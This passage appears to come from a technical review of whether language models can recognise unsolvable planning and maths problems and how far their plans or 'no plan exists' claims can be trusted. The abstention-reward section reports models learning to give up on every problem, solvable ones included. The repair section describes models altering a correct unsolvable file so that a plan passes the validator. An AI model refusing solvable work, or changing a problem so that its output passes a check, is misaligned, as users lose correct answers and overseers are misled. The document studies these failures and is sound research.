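| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing from the 10% mixture and needed 30%, which raised its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions to about 90%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model already gives occasionally, so it has little to strengthen in a model that hardly ever writes "I don't know". More unanswerable problems give the model more chances to produce the rewarded phrase.

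The two instruction-tuned models, by contrast, often reached high refusal rates within 50 training steps. That speed is easier to explain if training mainly taught them to report flaws they could already notice, as Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest, than if it taught them a new way to check problems.

Most accuracy losses were five points or less, but three of the four models lost seven to ten points on problems from a 2023 high-school competition. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. Faulty labels may have contributed to the losses. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini produced and judged 86.9% of them correctly made. For the rest, roughly one in eight, training rewarded the model for refusing a problem that was answerable or otherwise badly constructed.

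Song and colleagues also report that the training transfers beyond mathematics. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. They take this as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their answerable test sets consist of mathematics or related technical problems, so a model that refused every general-knowledge question would score just as well.

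### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Rewarding models for giving up can also cause problems by itself. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for success, a smaller reward *c* for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and nothing for an error.

In their simplest test, a small neural network had to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square near the start. The maze always had a solution. The network stopped using the safe square when *c* was 0.1, but soon retreated there every time when *c* was 0.3 or higher. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, likewise ended up abstaining on every training problem when *c* was 0.4.

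The cause is the one that makes a penalty useless once every response is "unsolvable". When nearly all of a model's attempts end the same way, their scores barely differ and the training signal fades, even if a better policy exists. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

(1 − *c*) log *p*(success) + *c* log(1 − *p*(error)).

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% now adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%. Under the ordinary reward, the smaller increase is worth one-fortieth as much as the larger one.

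On recent competition problems, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made errors on 8.9% of attempts under its most cautious setting, compared with 79.1% under the setting that rewarded only success. Its success rate was 3.1 points lower under the cautious setting. Nearly all the difference came from the model saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

The training transferred somewhat to AbstentionBench, where the model's F1 score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.472 at a mild setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. Unlike the factual test by Song and colleagues, this score also falls when a model abstains from questions it should answer. Still, the model learned to admit that it could not solve a problem, and the reward does not train it to distinguish a hard problem from an impossible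 one.

### Finding contradictions or recognizing the construction

A high detection rate after training could mean that the model searches for a proof, or that it has learned to recognize how the researchers made their unsolvable examples. Dead ends, bottlenecks and separate parts provide such cues in UnsolvableQA's Hamiltonian puzzles. A model can learn to look for points with only one connection, and a single one does prove that no route can visit every point and return to its start. But this check would miss a network that is impossible because many connections interact. After training, Qwen3-4B detected 94.5% of the impossible cycles but solved only 41.1% of the possible ones. This fits the use of a shortcut, though false alarms could also explain part of the result.

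Game24 is better evidence of real search. Its generator creates unsolvable problems by drawing random numbers and keeping the sets for which a complete search finds no solution, rather than by planting a flaw. The trained Qwen3-4B solved 94.5% of the solvable sets and detected 99% of the unsolvable ones. Clues such as unusually small numbers may help, but a model that solves nearly every solvable set can reasonably conclude that a set is unsolvable when it finds no solution.

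Detection of contradictory competition problems improved less, from 14.8% to 40.4%. A language model had written each contradiction to suit its problem, so there was no single pattern to learn.

Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, taught search more directly by training Llama-3-8B to imitate complete search trees, whose markers show whether each branch is open, a dead end or a solution. On Game24, the model solved every solvable test problem and stopped without a solution on 97 of 100 unsolvable ones. Models trained on the same task with ordinary step-by-step solutions, or with GRPO, invented answers to all 100. Kim and colleagues say the tree-trained model did better because it had explored the whole space of solutions.

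With these settings, running out of branches did not prove that no solution existed, because the program kept only the first five moves that the model proposed at each step, while four numbers allow up to 36 different first moves. Still, 97% detection with no failures on solvable problems is strong evidence that learning to search can produce the ability to detect unsolvable problems without a special reward for it.

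Training and testing a model on different causes of unsolvability would distinguish the two explanations more clearly. Researchers could train it on problems with contradictory goals and test it on problems with too little fuel, each paired with a solvable version that has one more unit of fuel. If the model had learned only what contradictory goals look like, it would give both versions the same answer.

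### Training on PDDL problems

None of these experiments trains a model on unsolvable PDDL problems and then tests whether it reports that no plan exists. Mazes are planning problems, but very simple ones, with one kind of action whose only precondition is an open square.

Transfer between PDDL domains is doubtful. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, paired with valid plans. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. It still solved none of those 500 after further training with rewards from the validator VAL. If learning to plan is this specific to the domain, learning to detect unsolvable problems could be too, although a larger model might generalize better.

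Their problem generator deliberately avoided unsolvable cases. The reward was 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan whose actions were all legal but missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition, and 0 for anything else. On an unsolvable problem, answering "no plan exists" would earn 0 and a legal plan that misses the goal would earn 0.1, so training with this reward would favour missed detections.

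In the closest existing work on PDDL, *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on questions from eight domains. Some of the questions were about reachability, meaning whether a given fact, or pair of facts, can ever become true. Asking whether a problem's goal is reachable is the same as asking whether the problem has a solution. The fine-tuned model improved substantially across the benchmark's seven kinds of question, and some of the improvement carried over to domains it had not seen.

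The negative examples, however, come only from methods that are quick to compute. One is relaxed reachability, another finds pairs of facts that cannot both be true, such as A on B and B on A, and a third finds fixed facts that were false from the start. A model trained on these questions gets practice with contradictory goals and missing boats, but not with problems like the van's, which require a search to settle.

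## How far can a model's plan, or its claim that none exists, be trusted?

Researchers measure detection and false-alarm rates on problems whose answers they already know. Someone who receives a plan, or a claim that none exists, wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both the model's error rates and the share of the problems it receives that are unsolvable.

### How often a returned plan is valid

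In the 2024 test on ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the solvable problems and called none of them impossible. It wrote a full but invalid plan for 54% of the unsolvable ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 problems like these, of which 100 are unsolvable. The 900 solvable problems lead to about 880 valid plans and 20 invalid ones, and the 100 unsolvable problems lead to another 54 plans, none of which can work. The share of valid plans is 880 / (880 + 20 + 54), or 92%. Other mixes give other results:

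| Unsolvable problems in 1,000 | Valid plans | Invalid plans for solvable problems | Plans for unsolvable problems | Share of plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 978 | 22 | 0 | 98% |
| 100 | 880 | 20 | 54 | 92% |
| 500 | 489 | 11 | 270 | 64% |

The model is the same in every row. Most planning benchmarks contain only solvable problems, so they measure the figure in the top row. If empty plans also count as plans, the figure in the bottom row falls to 57%.

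These error rates come from a 2024 model, so the percentages don't describe current models. The same calculation works for any model whose error rates are known.

### How often "no plan exists" is right

With random names, o1-preview detected 16% of the unsolvable problems and gave false alarms on 11.5% of the solvable ones. At those rates, if half of 1,000 problems are unsolvable, it answers "no plan exists" correctly 80 times and wrongly about 58 times, so that answer is right 58% of the time. If only 100 are unsolvable, it gives that answer correctly 16 times and wrongly about 104 times, so the answer is right 13% of the time.

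When a model claims that a problem is unsolvable, the odds that the claim is right are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. For o1-preview with random names, that ratio is 16 / 11.5, or about 1.4, so odds of 1 to 9 rise only to 1.4 to 9.

The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested detected only 8.9% of the unsolvable tasks, but gave just one false alarm in 1,440 attempts, so their detection rate was about 128 times their false-alarm rate. If one task in ten is unsolvable, their "unsolvable" answers are right 93% of the time. That figure depends on a single false alarm, though. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, which would lower the 93% to about 72%. Any other answer from these models tells you very little about whether a task is solvable. If half the tasks are unsolvable, such an answer lowers the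 probability that a particular task is unsolvable from 50% to 48%.

If unsolvable problems are rare, a model's claims that no plan exists may be wrong more often than right, even if it made no such errors in testing. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview called none of 600 solvable problems unsolvable, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.5%. If one problem in a hundred is unsolvable, then out of 1,000 problems the model would detect about three of the ten unsolvable ones and might wrongly flag as many as five solvable ones.

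It is unclear how often people ask for impossible plans, and it probably varies a lot. A company that plans similar deliveries every day may rarely ask for one, while an analyst who looks for attacks on a well-defended network may do so most of the time.

### What a validator can catch

If an accurate PDDL model of the problem exists, a validator can find every invalid plan. In the bottom row of the table above, it would reject the 281 invalid plans and accept the 489 valid ones. Every accepted plan would be valid, whatever the share of unsolvable problems.

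A false alarm gives the validator nothing to execute, as in the earlier network example, so the two kinds of error need different safeguards.

For agents, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a validator check each action before the agent carries it out, instead of leaving the model to decide when to check. In their experiments, this would have turned every forbidden action into an error the agent could recover from, though they leave open whether agents would do so. On an impossible task, the agent would also have to work out from the rejected actions that it should stop.

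### A loop of model and validator

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a system in which a model guesses plans and other programs check them. The system, LLM-Modulo, works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. If necessary, the model rewrites the plan in the format that the checking programs need.
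3. Those programs, called critics, examine the plan. For PDDL problems, the main critic can be the validator VAL. Other critics might check a budget or a timetable, and a language model can judge matters of style.
4. If all the critics responsible for correctness accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. If not, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The prompt may mention one mistake, all of them, or none.

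In practice, the loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. Valmeekam and colleagues ran it with o1-preview on several sets of difficult problems:

| Problems | o1-preview alone | In the loop | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 large Blocksworld problems | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| 55 Sokoban puzzles | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| 50 graph-coloring problems | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 | $56 |

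In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. The gains are large, but they depend on the model's guesses. The smaller o1-mini improved only from 0.9% to 10% on the same Blocksworld problems.

The loop never returns an invalid plan as long as its critics are correct. But as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, it finds a plan only if the model proposes a valid one. If the problem is unsolvable, no proposal can pass the critics.

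Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on A. The model might first stack A on B and then try to pick up B, and VAL would reject the plan because B is not clear. Next, the model might move A to the table and stack B on A. Every action is now legal, but VAL would report that A is not on B at the end. If the model then tried to pick up A, VAL would report that A is not clear. Each report is correct but covers only the latest plan, so the loop could continue until it ran out of rounds.

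Checking proposed answers cannot prove that none were missed. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) calls this limit a "completeness blind spot." For example, substituting 1 for *x* in *x*² = *x* shows that 1 is a solution, but not that 0 is another.

Running out of attempts can be evidence, though not proof, that a problem is unsolvable. The evidence is stronger when the loop rarely fails on solvable problems. On large Blocksworld problems, the loop with o1-preview failed 1.8% of the time. If one such problem in ten were unsolvable, about 86% of the runs that ended without a plan would be on unsolvable problems. On Sokoban, where the loop failed on 56.4% of the puzzles, the figure would be about 16%, assuming that all 55 puzzles had solutions. These estimates apply only to new problems that resemble the ones in the test.

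### Better support for "no plan exists"

A model can support its answer in at least three ways. Each leaves the user with something to trust:

| Support for the answer | What the user has to trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A complete planner searches a PDDL translation | The translation and the planner | The planner runs out of time, or correctly finds that a mistranslated problem is unsolvable |
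| The model writes and runs an exhaustive search | The program, including its version of the rules | The program has a mistake or stops too early |
| A separate program checks a certificate | The formal description and the checker | Nobody finds a certificate, or it applies to a mistranslated problem |

All three can prove that a formal problem has no solution, but none can show by itself that the problem matches what the user asked for.

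### One wrong letter in a precondition

In PDDL, the precondition for stacking block *x* on block *y* is `(and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))`. Suppose a model translating the rules from English mistakenly writes `(clear ?x)` instead of `(clear ?y)`. Picking up a block makes it no longer clear, so the hand can never hold a clear block and therefore can never stack anything.

In the three-block problem with C on A and B on the table, the goal is to have A on B. Under the correct rules, the actions can produce 22 states, and the goal can be reached in four actions. With the mistake, they can produce only six states, and A is not on B in any of them. A complete planner would correctly report that the problem as written in the file is unsolvable, even though the actual blocks problem has a solution.

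A certificate would not reveal the translation mistake. Let *S* be the set of all states in which A is not on B and the hand is either empty or holding exactly one block, with the held block not marked clear. *S* contains the initial state and no goal state, and no action in the mistranslated file leads out of *S*. A checker would therefore correctly accept *S* as proof that the file has no solution.

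Running a plan that ought to work can reveal such a mistake. VAL would reject the four-action plan at "stack A on B" because A is not clear. Someone who knows the rules would notice that the block in the hand doesn't have to be clear, and could correct the file.

### How well do models translate?

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, asked models to translate English descriptions into complete PDDL files. On 100 Blocksworld problems, a planner found plans for 64 of GPT-4o's translations, and 60 of those plans were correct. When GPT-4o wrote the plans directly, 33 were correct.

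The 36 translations that produced no plan matter more for recognizing unsolvable problems. Ordinary Blocksworld problems have solutions, so treating each of these failures as "no plan exists" would give a false-alarm rate of 36%. If one problem in ten were unsolvable and the method detected all of them, its "no plan exists" answers would still be right only 24% of the time. The 36% rate is a worst case, because some failures may have been syntax errors, which a planner can report separately.

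Some mistakes resembled the wrong letter above. Open-weight models often swapped the two blocks in the preconditions of "stack". GPT models sometimes omitted the fact that unstacking a block makes the one below it clear. In the three-block problem, that mistake would make A impossible to move, even after C was removed. Models also left out "clear" facts when the description was in everyday English, which rarely mentions them.

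Newer models translate better, at least in some settings. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that current models routinely translate goals for video-game tests correctly. The remaining failures come from ambiguous wording, details of the game's logic and unusual cases. But a planning problem also includes actions, and the mistake in the example above was in an action.

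It is also hard to tell whether a translation is right. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct rules and asked it to write only the objects, initial state and goal. Their system accepted a file if it passed several automatic checks, a planner found a valid plan for it, and a language model judged it faithful to the description. Otherwise GPT-4.1-mini received feedback and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

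In the hardest setting, with numbers and durations, the system accepted 73% of the files when the prompt contained an example, but only 7% matched the reference files. A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the gap doesn't mean most accepted files were wrong. But the language model that judged the files was unreliable. In a sample of 24 files, it agreed with a manual check on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Further runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of frequent acceptance and less consistent matches.

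### Repairing a problem that was right

The system that Rosa and colleagues tested accepts a translation only if it leads to a plan. If the user's problem is unsolvable, a faithful translation fails this test, and the model is asked to repair it. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has a similar step, whose prompt describes the model as "an expert at fixing unsolvable PDDL domain and problem files".

This makes sense if every request has a solution, since an unsolvable file must then contain a mistake. Otherwise it can turn a correct translation into an incorrect one. For example, if the van has fuel for two roads but needs to drive three, a model told to fix the file could add a unit of fuel. The planner would then find a plan that VAL accepts, but the real van would still run out of fuel, making this a missed detection.

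A safer system would treat "unsolvable" as a possible final answer. Before repairing anything, it could show the user which fact or rule it would change and let the user say whether the original was a translation error. The methods described earlier for finding excuses and explanations could help identify it.

### Letting the model write the search

A model that can run code doesn't need PDDL, because it can write a short program that searches every reachable state. This helps a user who just wants the right answer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) did not allow it in its tests on the eight-tile sliding puzzle, because an external algorithm would then solve the puzzle and the test would mainly measure whether the model could write valid code.

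The program can still be wrong if it treats two different states as the same and skips one, or if it prints "no solution" after reaching a time limit. It should report why it stopped and how many states it found. For the eight-tile puzzle, a complete search from an arrangement that cannot reach the goal finds 181,440 states. A smaller number would reveal a mistake, but most problems have no known total to compare with.

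Models can now also prove that some of their planning programs are correct. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote programs that each produce plans for a whole domain. For 12 of 13 domains, it proved that its program solves every problem that meets the stated conditions, writing the proofs in Lean so that a computer could check every step. Those conditions must guarantee that a solution exists, so the programs never need to answer "no plan exists". A similar proof for an exhaustive search program could rule out the programming mistakes above, but not a wrong description of the problem.

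### Letting the model propose a certificate

With a certificate, the user doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. The model can propose a set of states by any method, and a separate program checks the three conditions described earlier. A bad proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to systems that move according to equations, such as robots and aircraft. To prove that such a system is safe, the model proposes a formula that gives each state a number. The number must be zero or higher in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system must never move from a state where the number is zero or higher to one where it is negative. The states where the number is zero or higher play the same role as *S* in an unsolvability certificate.

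In one example, the system starts within 0.6 units of the point (0, 0), and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the formula 1 − *x*² − *y*², which is zero or higher inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The starting states lie inside this circle and the unsafe region lies outside it. The hard part was proving that the motion at the edge of the circle always points inward. An automatic solver ran out of time on this condition, but the model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

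The system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. The problems involved proving stability as well as safety. When the system ran out of candidates, Cao and colleagues recorded "search exhaustion" and did not conclude that the property was false.

*LeanPlan* (2026) comes closer to PDDL planning. Without human help, coding agents wrote Lean proofs that certain estimates of the remaining cost never exceed the true cost. If one of these estimates is infinite for the initial state, no plan exists. However, *LeanPlan* is designed to find lowest-cost plans, and neither project measures how often models can certify that a PDDL problem is unsolvable.

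### Does a plan need a guarantee?

Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2024 that a general reasoning system that confidently produces incorrect plans is unfit for safety-critical work or for settings where mistakes may be irreversible. In their view, high accuracy is not enough, especially if outsiders can't see how the system reaches its answers. They also noted that a classical planner solved their standard Blocksworld problems in about 0.12 seconds each, at almost no cost.

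A year later, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) added that false justifications for impossible plans might persuade inexperienced users. It recommends using reasoning models to generate candidates and external checks to decide whether they are correct.

One reply is that newer models make fewer mistakes. Without any tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested. Newer models are also better at detecting unsolvable problems. On the UnsolvableQA puzzles, excluding competition mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro detected 94.6% of the unsolvable ones and failed on only 2.2% of the solvable ones. If one puzzle in ten were unsolvable, the model would be right at least 83% of the time when it called a puzzle unsolvable, even if every failure on a solvable puzzle came from calling it unsolvable. The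 corresponding figure for o1-preview was 13%, though on different problems, which used random names.

Even with fewer mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems in that comparison. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check which plans were valid. They state that planning with a language model does not guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find a plan whenever one exists.

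The other reply is that a model can call a planner or validator itself. The guarantee would then again come from an external program, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, so the disagreement would mainly be about whether the model should decide when to use it. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely checked the state before acting, which is a reason to make checks compulsory, although newer models may be more careful.

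Both sides still need more evidence. The critics' evidence on unsolvable problems comes mainly from o1-preview, so they would need to show that current models with access to solvers still make undetected mistakes often enough to matter. They would also need a way to ensure that the formal problem matches the real one, because a guarantee about a mistranslated problem may not hold for the real one.

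Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model needs to know how often it recognizes unsolvable problems and how often it wrongly calls solvable ones unsolvable, both with and without tools. Measuring this requires PDDL problems that a planner has already shown to be solvable or unsolvable. Users also need to show that the model calls the solver when it should, translates the problem faithfully, and doesn't report a timeout as proof that no plan exists.

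A model would have to attempt about 3,000 solvable problems without a single false alarm before testers could say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to problems like those in the test. Trusting a certificate doesn't require such a test, because the checker verifies each answer separately.
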